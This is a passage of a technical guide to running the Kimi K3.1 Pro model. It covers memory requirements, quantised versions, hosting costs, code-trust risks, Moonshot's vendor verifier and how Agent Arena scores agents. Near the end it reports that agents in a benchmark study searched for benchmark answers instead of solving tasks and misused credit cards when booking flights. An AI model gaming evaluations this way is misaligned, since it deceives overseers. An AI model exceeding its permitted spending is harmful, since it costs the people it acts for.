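The difference between 1.4 and 1.56 TB matters for a server with eight B200s. A buyer who relied on the lower figure would expect 136 GB to spare, but Spheron warns that the server would load most of the weights and then run out of memory. The hosting company Umans reached the same conclusion in *Kimi K3 from day zero* and named two B200 servers or one B300 server as the smallest workable options.

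One B300 server is enough to run K3.1 Pro. Spheron ran the model on one and measured 2,073 output tokens per second across 64 simultaneous requests, or about 32 tokens per second for each. Spheron had to limit the server to 256 simultaneous requests before it would start. This limit is consistent with KDA's fixed memory use per request, since every request needs its own set of states, however short its text.

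vLLM is more cautious than the table and writes that K3 "can barely fit" on one such server. Subtracting the weights from the total memory gives too hopeful a result, because the accelerators also need room for temporary results and for their own copies of some data. When software splits each layer across all eight accelerators, which gives individual users quick answers, vLLM finds that the space for text is limited.

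OpenZeka also ran K3 on one B300 server with the full context window of one million tokens enabled. The test used prompts of about 128 tokens, so it shows that K3 runs on the server with this setting, but not how well it handles long documents there.

Older accelerators can work in larger numbers. vLLM's deployment guide for K3 includes a configuration for two H200 servers. The guide and vLLM's launch post leave out the H100, but Hyperstack got K3 running on 32 of them in July with the full context window. According to Spheron's figures, each 80 GB accelerator holds about 60 GB of weights and related data. The total across the group is roughly 1,908 GB because some parts are stored in several copies, and only about 3.6 GB per accelerator remains for the key–value cache.

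The H100 also can't calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, so it converts the weights to 16 bits as it runs. Spheron cites one deployment on 32 H100s that produced 5.8 tokens per second for one user and a combined 14 for four users.

### Why Moonshot recommended 64 accelerators

According to Spheron, Moonshot recommended a "supernode" for K3, meaning 64 or more accelerators with links fast enough for them to work almost as one machine. Eight B300s can hold the model, so 64 is not the minimum.

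The recommendation makes sense for a service with many users. The weights fill about two thirds of the memory on eight B300s, but would fill about 13 per cent on 64 GB200s, leaving far more room for users' texts. Each accelerator would also hold 14 of the 896 experts in each layer, rather than the 112 it would hold in a server of eight, so it would have fewer weights to read at each step. Spheron adds that spare capacity lets a service keep running when something fails.

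Adding accelerators doesn't make every answer faster, because tokens have to travel between machines when the experts are spread across many of them. vLLM warns that the network can then limit the speed for each user. A company with a few dozen staff using the model could reasonably start with one B300 server. If its staff regularly work with hundreds of thousands of tokens, it should test that load before buying.

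### Why a large disk can't replace memory

A desktop computer can easily have a 2 TB drive, which is large enough for the files. But reading the weights from the drive as needed is slow, because the model generates one token at a time and must read all the active parameters again for each.

Even when the weights are in fast memory, the time taken to read them usually limits how quickly a single user gets output. In *Your GPU Is Mostly Waiting* (2026), Bartlett tested a model with 27 billion parameters on an RTX 3090, a graphics card for home computers. The card processed a prompt at 1,540 tokens per second but wrote only 44 per second. It can process a prompt's tokens together, using the weights it reads for many tokens at once, but it has to read the weights again for every token it writes.

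At 4 bits per parameter, 104 billion active parameters take up 52 GB. A good desktop drive reads about 7 GB per second, so each token would take more than 7 seconds if the computer kept none of the parameters in memory. An answer of 1,000 tokens would take about two hours. K3 always generates reasoning before its answer, which adds many more tokens.

The files that Moonshot published would take longer, nearly 20 seconds per token, because many of the active parameters are stored at 16 bits and the computer would have to read about 137 GB from the drive. It would be faster to keep the 111 GB that every token needs in ordinary memory and read only the chosen experts from the drive. Those come to about 26 GB per token, which takes nearly 4 seconds to read, or less if the previous token used some of the same experts. By comparison, a B300 reads its own memory at about 8 TB per second, more than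 a thousand times faster than the drive.

Some hobbyists have tried approaches like this. gavamedia's *deltafin*, a program for Apple computers, downloads experts as the model needs them and keeps them on the local disk. This avoids downloading everything in advance, but the program has to fetch each new expert over the internet, which is usually much slower than reading it from a drive.

*Homelabber’s second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s* (Downing, 2026) describes a more elaborate home server that ran K3 at 3.11 tokens per second. The builder used Intel Optane, a discontinued type of memory that is slower than ordinary memory but faster than a drive. Moving nearly half of the model into ordinary memory raised the speed by 41 per cent. At 3.11 tokens per second, 1,000 tokens take over five minutes. That is tolerable for an overnight job but slow for conversation, and an agent writing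 tens of thousands of tokens would need hours.

### Smaller versions of K3

Quantisation can shrink the model further by storing each parameter in fewer bits. The quantised versions below are all of K3. Programs that run them may need an update before they can run a quantised K3.1 Pro.

Unsloth published several smaller versions and compared them with the original. In the table, "Same first choice" is the share of positions in a test text where the smaller model and the original gave the highest probability to the same next token. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

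| Unsloth's version of K3 | File size | Memory needed | Same first choice | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit, small | 594 GB | 610 GB | 78.9% | 2.58 |
| 1-bit, medium | 649 GB | 665 GB | 81.2% | 2.36 |
| 2-bit, small | 711 GB | 726 GB | 84.1% | 2.13 |
| 2-bit, large | 861 GB | 880 GB | 90.4% | 1.74 |
| Lossless | 1,560 GB | 1.6 TB | – | 1.46 |

The names give only approximate bit counts. The smallest version uses about 1.7 bits per parameter on average, because Unsloth keeps some parts at higher precision. Unsloth's 4-bit version takes up 1,510 GB, only slightly less than the original, because Moonshot already published K3's experts in 4 bits. For a model published at 16 bits, a 4-bit version would be about a quarter of the original size.

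Unsloth's 78.9 per cent "accuracy" figure is the share of positions where the model's first choice of token matches the original's, not the share of questions it answers correctly. About one token in five therefore differs. Many of these differences are harmless, such as a synonym. But in a long agent task, a wrong file name or command can spoil the later steps, and these measurements don't show how often that happens. The large 2-bit version is safer for such work, though it still differs at about one position in ten.

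The smallest version needs far more memory than an ordinary desktop has. Unsloth suggests a Mac Studio linked to a second machine with 128 GB of memory. In a post on Hugging Face, Unsloth reported 36 tokens per second on four B200s, but its guide gives about 20 for B200s. Qtum ran the two quantised versions in its *Kimi-K3-GGUF* on one server with eight H100s and 2 TB of RAM. The original model wouldn't fit in the H100s' memory alone.

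A version's size is a poor guide to its quality. Unsloth measured a rival's 619 GB version at a perplexity of 54.56 (lower is better), more than 20 times that of its own smaller version. Unsloth has an interest in that comparison, but the gap is too large to ignore, and anyone choosing a version would benefit from checking test results before downloading hundreds of gigabytes.

Two even smaller versions are more experimental. One of them, *Kimi-K3-REAP55-IQ1_M-GGUF*, keeps only 400 of the 896 experts in each layer, a cut of 55 per cent, and stores the rest of the model at about 2.15 bits per parameter. It takes up 319 GiB (about 343 GB). Its maker describes it as highly experimental and intended mainly for comparison. Removing experts may do little harm on common tasks but much more on rare tasks that depended on them.

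*Kimi K3 GGUF*, another upload on Hugging Face, keeps every expert in 330 GB, or less than one bit per parameter. Its maker reports the same scores as the original on HumanEval (164 short programming problems) and GSM8K (school-level maths problems). The score falls from 85 to 79.5 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 96 to 92.5 per cent on the AIME maths competition. These losses are surprisingly small for such strong compression, and the maker has not yet explained the method. Results on short problems are also weak evidence of how well the model handles long agent tasks, which most people would want K3.1 Pro for.

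## Ways to run it: own servers, another host or Moonshot's service

An organisation can use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's API, through another company that hosts a copy, or on machines it owns or rents.

| | Moonshot's service | Another host | Own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Per token | Per token, close to Moonshot's price | Fixed, however little the model is used |
| Who receives the data | Moonshot | The host, under its own terms | Nobody else, though a landlord controls rented machines |
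| Speed | 77 tokens per second at launch, faster with Highspeed | Varies widely | Depends on the machines and the number of users |
| Effort | Open an account | Open an account and test the copy | Set up, secure, test and maintain a cluster |

Cost alone rarely justifies running a copy, because it is cheaper than the API only if the machines are busy for most of the month. Better reasons are to protect confidential data, to customise the model heavily or to keep one version of it for years.

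### Moonshot's service

K3.1 Pro launched at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The Highspeed version cost $4 and $20, and both versions charged $0.20 per million tokens for cached input, which is text the service has recently processed and kept. *Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro API* (Together AI, 2026), a December guide from a competing host, lists the same $2 and $10 for the copy Together AI runs. That suggests Moonshot's rates haven't changed, but they are worth checking before setting a budget.

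The price of cached input matters most for agents, which resend the whole conversation at every step. Pipeshift's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3* cites Moonshot as saying that more than 90 per cent of input in coding work comes from the cache. At 90 per cent, the average input price falls from $2 to $0.38 per million tokens. TrustList, a software directory, lists separate charges for storing text in the cache, at $2 per million tokens for five minutes and $4 for an hour.

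Artificial Analysis measured an average cost of $2.11 per task at launch. K3.1 Pro generated 150 million output tokens over the whole test set, against a median of 87 million for comparable models. The output alone would cost about $1,500 at list price. The service produced 77 tokens per second, only slightly below the average of 81, but users wait noticeably longer for a finished task because the model also generates about 1.7 times as many tokens as the median.

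Highspeed should reach roughly 150 to 230 tokens per second if Moonshot's claim of two to three times the speed is right. As Franzen points out, it only speeds up text generation. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for software tests gains little from paying double.

Willison noted that K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as GPT-6.1 Sol. 虎嗅网's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives the price of a million input tokens plus a million output tokens as $12 for K3.1 Pro and $0.75 for two other Chinese models, MiniMax M3.1 Flash and, outside peak hours, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. A model that costs 16 times as much per token can still be cheaper overall if it finishes work that the others leave for a person to repair, so an organisation has to compare the models on its own tasks.

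Subscribers to Moonshot's apps have usage limits instead of paying per token. The same article describes a Reddit user who asked for a simple 3D game demo and used up a five-hour allowance in about ten minutes without getting a result.

Moonshot's service takes almost no effort to start using, and customers get the model as Moonshot intended it. But Moonshot receives their data and can withdraw a model. TrustList reports that Moonshot planned to close the K2 series to new users on 31 October and retire it by the end of December. Anyone who built a product on K2 through the API therefore has to move it.

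### Other hosts and their prices

Together AI offers K3.1 Pro with the full context window, as well as fine-tuning. Microsoft (2026) announced on 10 November that customers of Foundry, its AI platform, could use a copy run by the hosting company Fireworks. On launch day, *Kimi K3.1 Pro API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the comparison site ModelIndex.ai, listed both of Moonshot's versions in the MXFP4 number format, which K3's published expert weights also use.

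| Service | Input | Cached input | Output | Number format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | MXFP4 |
| Moonshot Highspeed | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | MXFP4 |
| Together AI | $2.00 | Ask the host | $10.00 | Ask the host |
| Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry | $2.05 | $0.20 | $10.35 | Ask the host |

Per million tokens, the two outside hosts charge the same as Moonshot or up to 3.5 per cent more. The reasons to use them are where the data goes, contracts a company already has, and having a second supplier if Moonshot runs short of capacity.

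Microsoft's partner Fireworks supplies the machines and software that run the model, while Microsoft handles deployment and governance. Microsoft offers the model as a "Global Standard" deployment, which in its cloud usually means that requests may be processed in any region. A customer with strict data rules should ask what each company stores and in which countries it processes requests. Customers should also ask any host whether it has the agreement with Moonshot that the licence requires of larger hosts.

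More competition may follow, judging by K3. In early October, ModelIndex.ai's *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 providers for the older model, and they differed far more than the hosts of K3.1 Pro do now:

| K3 host, October 2026 | Input | Cached input | Output | Tokens per second | Wait for first token | Uptime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relace | $0.652 | $0.45 | $13.00 | 150 | 1.1 s | 90.1% |
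| InferenceNet | $0.67 | $0.22 | $14.00 | 7 | 57.9 s | 99.8% |
| Wafer | $0.70 | $0.45 | $15.00 | 69 | 0.87 s | 99.5% |

Relace charged far less for input than the $3 that Moonshot charged for K3, but more for cached input, which was about $0.30 at Moonshot. For an agent with 90 per cent of its input in the cache, the saving is much smaller, with an average input price of $0.47 at Relace and $0.57 at Moonshot. Relace was the fastest of the three but the least reliable. Its uptime of 90.1 per cent would mean about 71 hours of failures if it held for a month.

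### Setting up a copy on your own servers

The model fits on one server with eight B300s or two servers with eight H200s each. vLLM's recipe for K3 also lists AMD's MI355X among the accelerators its developers have verified. Umans cautions that a useful production system is larger than the minimum.

The first step is to download the files from Hugging Face. Choosing a specific revision of the repository and recording its identifier helps ensure that every server gets the same files and that no later change goes unnoticed. K3's weights came in 96 files, so a dropped connection can easily leave one incomplete.

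The second step is to check the download. Hyperstack did this for K3 with a script that went through Hugging Face's list of files and added up the bytes on disk, which catches missing or shortened files. To catch altered ones, an administrator can compute each file's SHA-256 hash, a short code that changes if any byte does, and compare it with the hash on Hugging Face. A match proves that the copy is the same as the repository's, but not that the repository's files are harmless. The weights carry little risk of that kind because Moonshot distributes them in the safetensors format, which holds only numbers and labels. The Python code that comes with them needs a separate review.

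### What trust_remote_code permits

Transformers, Hugging Face's standard library for loading models, contains code for many common designs. For other designs, it can download Python files from the model's repository and run them, but only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The loading examples on Moonshot's K3.1 Pro page include this setting.

With the setting on, the repository's code runs with all the permissions of the person or service that starts it. It could read files, copy passwords or access keys from the computer's settings, or open connections to other machines. There is no sign that Moonshot's code does any of this. But an attacker using a stolen account could add harmful code to a legitimate repository, and a server that always fetches the newest version would run it at the next restart.

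The review is manageable because the Python files are tiny compared with the weights. A programmer should look for network connections, commands passed to the operating system, and access to files outside the model's own folder. The server should then load only the revision the programmer read. Running the model in a container with no internet access and no stored credentials limits the damage if the programmer missed something.

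Serving software reduces the problem but does not always remove it. vLLM has its own implementation of K3's network, yet the quick-start command in vLLM's launch post still turns the setting on. In such cases a program typically uses the repository's code for smaller jobs, such as splitting text into tokens or preparing images, so that code needs the same review.

### Loading and testing the model

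The third step is to start the model in vLLM or SGLang. Moonshot's Hugging Face page offers a one-line vLLM command, but it doesn't set the number of accelerators, and vLLM defaults to one. The vLLM project's detailed recipes are a better starting point. The K3 recipe calls for a container image (a prepared software package) built for CUDA 13, the current generation of NVIDIA's programming platform. CUDA 13 needs an NVIDIA driver from the r580 series or later, so older drivers must be upgraded first.

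SGLang reached version 1.0 on 4 December. LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026), from the organisation behind the project, presents it as a consolidation of earlier work with clearer rules on compatibility and upgrades. That is welcome to anyone who has to maintain a server for years. The Korean guide *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (2026) gives several details that matter for K3.1 Pro:

- The new version refuses to start with some wrong settings that the previous series adjusted or ignored after a warning, so an old start command may fail.
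- Its new request router does not encrypt connections, limit request rates or check customers' API keys. A company that uses it needs another program in front of it for those jobs.
- The 1.0.0 release lacks a security fix that blocks private network addresses in links to images. K3.1 Pro accepts images, so a user might send a link that makes the server fetch something from the company's internal network. The fix exists in the project's development version.

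Which program works better depends on the hardware and the job. In *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user reports that SGLang ran K3 on two H200 servers, while vLLM's early K3 version failed because of a memory bug during loading. GPUStack, which makes cluster-management software, tested both programs on a B300 server. According to 中华网's *GPUStack Day 0 支持 Kimi-K3* (2026), vLLM finished ten simultaneous requests of 64,000 tokens each in 100.5 seconds and SGLang in 150.8. With 200,000 tokens each, vLLM took 295.2 seconds and SGLang 225.3.

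The reversal was mainly due to decode context parallelism, a setting that divides the key–value cache among all eight accelerators. The testers had turned it on in SGLang but not in vLLM. vLLM also supports it for K3.1 Pro, so people who work with very long documents should try it before they switch programs. The testers also found that allocating 95 per cent of the accelerators' memory to vLLM led to out-of-memory errors under load.

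The last step is testing, best done in order of increasing difficulty: a short question, an image, a tool call, a very long document, and then many requests at once. K3's answer to the same prompt can vary with the other requests the server is handling, according to the developers of LMCache, a program that stores earlier work for reuse. They recommend comparing scores over a set of questions rather than answers token by token.

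### Huawei's Atlas A3 and Ascend 950

TechNode reports that Huawei supports K3.1 Pro on its Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems, through SGLang and vLLM Ascend, a version of vLLM for Huawei's accelerators. This matters most in China, because the US bans the sale of Blackwell chips there. Chinese organisations can also use Alibaba Cloud's Zhenwu M890 supernode.

Of the two Huawei systems, the one with Ascend 950 chips is probably better suited to the model. Huawei said in 2025 that the Ascend 950 would calculate directly in MXFP4. The older chips in the Atlas A3 can't, so they have to convert the weights to another format, as the H100 does. Huawei's announcement shows that the software runs, but a buyer still needs speed measurements and a quality test on the exact system on offer. Companies outside China should take legal advice first, because the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that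 using some Ascend chips could breach American export rules.

### When renting a cluster beats the API

A rented cluster costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so the comparison depends on how much work the cluster does. Hyperstack's 32 H100s cost $64 an hour in July, or $46,080 for a 30-day month. This was a spot price, which is low because the owner can take the machines back at short notice.

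The same money buys 4.6 billion output tokens from Moonshot at $10 per million. To match that, the cluster would have to generate about 1,780 tokens per second around the clock. The H100 deployment that Spheron cites produced 14 per second for four users. Serving more users would raise that rate, but it would have to rise more than a hundredfold.

A server with eight B300s is a better candidate, since Spheron measured 2,073 output tokens per second on one handling 64 simultaneous requests. The calculation here assumes that this server also costs $64 an hour, or $8 per accelerator, but anyone repeating the calculation should use a current quote.

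| Share of full capacity used | Output tokens in a month | Rent | Moonshot's charge for the output | Rent per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.37 billion | $46,080 | $53,730 | $8.58 |
| 50% | 2.69 billion | $46,080 | $26,870 | $17.15 |
| 10% | 0.54 billion | $46,080 | $5,370 | $85.76 |

The server breaks even at 86 per cent of capacity. At $5 per accelerator it would break even at 54 per cent, and at $12 it could not break even on output alone, even at full capacity.

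Moonshot also charges for input, which makes renting a server more competitive. If a job uses ten input tokens for each output token and 90 per cent of them come from the cache, the input adds $3.80 to the price of every million output tokens. Break-even then falls to 62 per cent. That figure is optimistic, because a rented server also has to process the input and would therefore produce fewer output tokens.

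GPUStack's test provides a check for work that is mostly processing input. SGLang took 225.3 seconds to process two million input tokens, for which Moonshot would charge $4 if none were cached. At that rate, Moonshot would charge $64 for an hour's input, the same as the assumed hourly rent, before counting any output. Real traffic might run faster, because the test used a small draft model to guess several tokens ahead for K3 to check at once, and the random test text made those guesses almost useless.

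Few offices keep a server 86 per cent busy. A server that is fully loaded for eight hours on 22 working days is in use for 24 per cent of the month, and Moonshot would charge about $13,100 for the same output. Renting a server for only those 176 hours would cost $11,264, but someone would have to load 1.5 TB of weights every morning, and machines might not be available.

The rent also doesn't cover staff or backup hardware. An engineer who costs $12,000 a month adds a quarter to the bill, and a second server for emergencies doubles the rent. At full load, each of the 64 users receives about 32 tokens per second, less than half the speed of Moonshot's API. Serving fewer users at once makes each answer faster but lowers the server's total output.

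Better software can lower the break-even point. In October, NVIDIA engineers published a faster version of the part of vLLM that generates K3's output. *vLLM 深度优化 Kimi K3 推理* (杨, 2026) reports that it reached 842 tokens per second for a single request on 16 GB300s with a draft model, 1.73 times the earlier speed. Total output rose by 1.5 to 2 times in many of the set-ups they tried. A similar gain on the B300 server would bring break-even down to between 43 and 57 per cent. But hosts can use the same software and may then lower their prices.

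### How a copy can behave worse than the original

Two services can run identical weights and give answers of different quality. Users of Moonshot's earlier models complained that test scores varied between hosts, and Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces a significant share of these cases to wrong sampling settings. The best known of these settings is temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely token. A host that applies another model's usual setting can lower the quality of every answer without causing an error message.

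A wrong chat template does similar damage. The template turns a conversation into the single text that the model takes as input, with markers for where each speaker begins and where the tools are described. The model was trained on one exact layout, and if a host uses a different one, the model may ignore instructions, fail to stop, or include its private reasoning in the answer.

K3 is also sensitive to missing conversation history. Its model card tells programmers to include the model's complete earlier messages, with their reasoning and tool calls, in each new request, but many chat programs keep only the visible answers. The card includes a test for this. In an earlier message, the model thought of five numbers but told the user only three, and the user now asks for the other two. Those numbers, 215 and 222, appear only in the reasoning, so the model has to guess if the set-up has dropped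 it.

Agents are most affected by broken tool calls. To use a tool, the model writes its name and inputs in a fixed format, and the serving software has to recognise the call and pass it on. The chance of a failure grows with the number of calls in a task. If 99 per cent of calls succeed, an agent that needs 100 in a row has a 37 per cent chance of finishing without a failure. If 99.9 per cent succeed, the chance is 90 per cent.

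Coarser quantisation is harder to notice, because short answers often look normal. A host can also compress K3.1 Pro's key–value cache, which vLLM can store in an 8-bit format or in NVFP4, a 4-bit format from NVIDIA. A host could therefore truthfully advertise the original weights and still lose some accuracy in long conversations. Customers should ask about the format of both the weights and the cache.

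### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot first released a test for tool calls alone. It had seen "significant differences" between hosts, according to Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, and worried that customers were choosing on price and speed while overlooking accuracy. The Kimi Vendor Verifier, which came out with the model K2.6, covers more kinds of fault:

| Test | What it involves | Fault it can expose |
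|---|---|---|
| Parameter check | Requests with forbidden settings | Wrong sampling settings |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images, about five minutes | Broken image handling |
| MMMU Pro | Questions about varied images | Errors in preparing images |
| AIME 2025 | Competition maths with long reasoning | Cache errors and coarse quantisation |
| Tool-call test | Conversations in which tools are available | Missing or malformed tool calls |
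| SWE-Bench | Whole programming tasks | Faults that build up over many steps |

A host has to pass the parameter check before the other tests begin. EvalScope, a separate project, has its own version of this check, described in its guide *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*. It sends small requests with altered values for temperature and four other settings. The host should accept the defaults and reject the altered values, and it fails if it silently accepts a wrong one.

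To test tool calls, the verifier sends the host conversations that Moonshot has already run on its own API. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the program then compares how each response ended and which tools the model called. The main result is an F1 score, which drops when the host misses calls or adds extra ones. For example, if Moonshot's API calls a tool in 100 conversations and the host does so in 90, including 80 of those 100, the score is 2 × 80 ÷ (100 + 90), or about 0.84. A second measure is the share of calls whose inputs have the right format.

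This test measures how closely a host resembles Moonshot's own service, which isn't quite the same as how good the host is, so a host that corrected a mistake in that service would lose points. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it grades. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, Moonshot AI responded by citing a comparison by the testing company Andon Labs that also favoured the official API. Five of the six tests are public, which is a stronger safeguard because a host can run them and dispute the result. Moonshot withheld the SWE-Bench test because it depends on the company's sandbox.

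The published reference scores for Moonshot's API are 91.0 on OCRBench, 98.4 on AIME 2025 and 78.8 on the image version of MMMU Pro. They date from K2.6, so matching them doesn't show that a host's copy of K3.1 Pro works correctly. The parameter check also needs updating. It expects a value of 0.95 for top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens, but Moonshot used 1.0 when it tested K3 on agent tasks.

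A customer can still use the method by running the public tests on Moonshot's K3.1 Pro API and then on the copy, with the same settings. Repeated runs matter because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and at a score near 98 per cent, chance alone moves a single run by two points or more. Moonshot averages 32 runs, which reduces this variation to about half a point. At K2.6's limit of 98,304 tokens per answer, the 960 answers from 32 runs would cost at most $944 in output on the K3.1 Pro API.

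People with their own servers need machine time rather than money to run the tests. Moonshot's full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20s each. The quick image test and the tool-call test are worth repeating after every software update, and the long maths test whenever the number format changes.

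## What the Agent Arena ranking measures

When Moonshot released the weights, K3.1 Pro ranked 13th among all models on Agent Arena and first among open-weight models. Agent Arena is a public ranking of agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as web search or a command line. The company Arena runs the ranking and calculates the scores from what happens when people use agents on its website for their own tasks.

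K3.1 Pro scored +5.1 per cent in the Agent Arena ranking, against +0.9 per cent for K3, according to *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). K3.1 Pro also came first among open-weight models in all three of the ranking's categories: work, coding and chat. The score, called net improvement, estimates how much better or worse a model does than the average model in the ranking. It does not mean that K3.1 Pro finishes 5.1 per cent more tasks. Arena averaged five measures to calculate the score, and only one of them records whether users confirmed that a task had succeeded.

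The result draws on more than 17,500 sessions, which is almost certainly the count for K3.1 Pro alone, not for all models. Arena counted 128,244 sessions in one week around the ranking's opening in June, when it had 18 entries. That averages about 1,000 sessions a day per entry, so 17,500 is plausible for K3.1 Pro's first 12 days.

### From a session to a score

Arena's older rankings use votes between pairs of answers. Agents are harder to compare this way, because one task can take dozens of steps and produce a whole folder of files. Arena therefore scores each agent session separately:

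1. A user opens Agent Mode on Arena's website and describes a task. Arena draws the model for the session at random, with a known probability for each model.
2. The model works on the task with the tools in Arena's harness. It can run commands, write files, search the web and ask the user questions.
3. The user responds. Every turn has buttons to approve or disapprove, and many users also write praise, complaints or corrections. Meanwhile, Arena's software logs the agent's commands and errors.
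4. Arena converts this record into an outcome for each measure, which it calls a signal. If the user's last click on a task was "approve", for example, the task counts as a confirmed success.
5. For each signal, Arena compares the model's average outcome with that of the average model. It then averages the differences to get net improvement.

The random draw makes the comparison fair by giving each model a similar mix of easy and hard tasks, so a large difference in outcomes must come from the model. If users chose the model themselves, they might save their hardest tasks for the models with the best reputations, and those models would look worse than they are. Arena calls its method "causal tracing". The method could also measure other parts of an agent, such as its tools or standing instructions, if Arena assigned those at random too. So far the ranking covers only the main model, which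 decides which tools to use.

Arena published the formula for one signal. For a model *t*, the estimated effect is:

**effect of *t* = (Σ wᵢYᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ, over sessions with *t*) − (Σ wᵢYᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ, over all sessions)**

Yᵢ is the outcome of session *i*, for example 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The weight wᵢ is q ÷ p, where p is the probability that Arena drew that session's model and q is what that probability would be if every model were equally likely. The weights stop a model that Arena draws often from dominating the average. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight than old ones.

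Here is an invented example with three models and 400 sessions:

| Invented model | Share of sessions | Sessions | Successes | Success rate | Weight per session | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 200 | 100 | 50% | 0.67 | −10 points |
| B | 25% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 1.33 | 0 |
| C | 25% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 1.33 | +10 points |

Without weights, the overall success rate would be 230 out of 400, or 57.5 per cent, because model A ran half the sessions. With weights, it is 60 per cent, the plain average of the three rates, so C's effect is +10 points. If C's effects on the other four signals were +4, +6, 0 and −5 points, its net improvement would be the average of all five effects, 15 ÷ 5, or +3 points.

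### What makes up the 5.1 per cent

The release-day reports by 凤凰网 and 问舟 give four components of K3.1 Pro's score. They average 6.5 per cent, well above the headline figure, because a fifth signal was still part of the ranking in early November. That signal, tool hallucination, penalises a model for calling a tool that does not exist. If the five signals count equally, as Arena's method implies, K3.1 Pro's score on the missing one must have been about −0.5 per cent:

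(7.9 + 7.7 + 6.5 + 3.9 − 0.5) ÷ 5 = 5.1

Because the published figures are rounded, the true value could be anywhere from just below zero to about −1 per cent.

| Signal | What Arena counted in early November | K3.1 Pro | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bash reliability | Mistakes per command in bash, a common command-line program | +7.9% | −4.5% |
| Praise versus complaint | Tasks in which the user's praise outnumbers complaints | +7.7% | +1.3% |
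| Steerability | How seldom the user has to correct the agent, and how well it responds | +6.5% | – |
| Confirmed success | Tasks on which the user's last click was "approve" | +3.9% | +3.8% |
| Tool hallucination | Tasks in which the agent calls a tool that does not exist | about −0.5% (calculated) | – |
| Net improvement | Average of the five | +5.1% | +0.9% |

By the same arithmetic, the 12.4-point rise in bash reliability adds 2.5 points to the average, about 60 per cent of K3.1 Pro's 4.2-point lead over K3. Praise versus complaint adds 1.3 points, steerability and tool hallucination together add about 0.4, and confirmed success adds only 0.02.

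K3.1 Pro makes far fewer mistakes on the command line than K3, and its users sound more satisfied, but they were no more likely to approve the final result. K3 may usually have recovered from its mistakes and finished the job anyway, in which case the new model would save users time and tokens without completing many more tasks. Alternatively, too few users may click the buttons for a modest improvement to show up.

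K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on bash reliability and steerability but came fourth among them on confirmed success. An organisation that cares mainly about whether a job gets done should therefore also try the models that ranked higher on confirmed success.

### Why K3 scored higher in July

K3 also ranked first among open-weight models when it was new. *Kimi K3 (Max) Claims Top Spot Among Open-Weight Models*, a short summary of the July results, gives K3's net improvement as +9.75 per cent. By November it was +0.9 per cent. If the July figure is right, K3 lost almost nine percentage points in a little over three months, though nothing suggests that the model itself got worse.

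Much of the fall is probably due to stronger competition, since the score compares each model with the average. If a fourth model with a success rate of 80 per cent joined the invented ranking above, the average would rise from 60 to 65 per cent. C's effect would then drop from +10 to +5 points, though its success rate stayed at 70 per cent. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists many strong new models between July and November, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in early September and Claude Opus 5.5 at the end of that month.

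Only scores from the same date are comparable, so K3.1 Pro's +5.1 per cent in November is not a worse result than K3's +9.75 per cent in July. In the November scores, K3.1 Pro was clearly ahead.

Arena also changed two of the signals in the autumn, which may have lowered K3's score further.

### How scoring rules can reorder a ranking

Until 12 October, the command-line signal was called bash recovery and measured how many more commands an agent needed after an error before one worked. Arena found that the simple rules for identifying failed commands were sometimes wrong. For example, they counted some searches that found nothing as errors, though an empty result can be correct. They also missed some errors in piped commands, where one program passes its output to the next and a failure early in the chain can go unnoticed.

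The other problem was that the old score covered only sessions in which something had gone wrong. In an invented example, two models each run 1,000 commands. Model A makes 5 mistakes and needs four more commands to recover from each, while model B makes 100 and recovers with the next command. The old score would rank B first, but most people would rather work with A. The new score counts failures per command, so A ranks first, with a failure rate of 0.5 per cent against B's 10 per cent.

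The steerability score had a similar flaw until 30 September. It measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that was right the first time got no credit. Arena now assesses every turn it can judge. It acknowledged that many models moved in the ranking when it changed the command-line score, and said it would publish recalculated scores.

Correcting these grading errors changed the order of the models, although the models had not changed. K3.1 Pro joined the ranking on 24 October, after both corrections, so its lead on these two signals does not depend on the old rules.

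Some of the same problem may remain in the two signals that depend on user feedback. Random assignment makes the models' sessions comparable at the start, but not every user clicks a button or writes a comment. If users who get a poor result tend to leave without doing either, many of a weak model's failures go unrecorded, and praise and confirmed success would understate the gap between good and bad models.

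Another language model now judges bash reliability by reading each command and deciding whether the agent made a mistake. In a separate study, Arena found that such judges prefer their own responses 70 per cent more often than people do. The bias is probably smaller here, because whether a command failed is a more factual question than which answer is better. But a judge could still slightly favour its own developer's models.

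Rankings with fixed tasks and automatic marking have their own grading problems. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) ran 21,730 agent attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks and used language models to help inspect the logs. Some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, and others had misused credit cards when booking flights. A grader that checks only the final answer could pass both. Agent Arena avoids the first problem because its users bring tasks with no published answer, but users may not notice the second.

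### How secure the first place is

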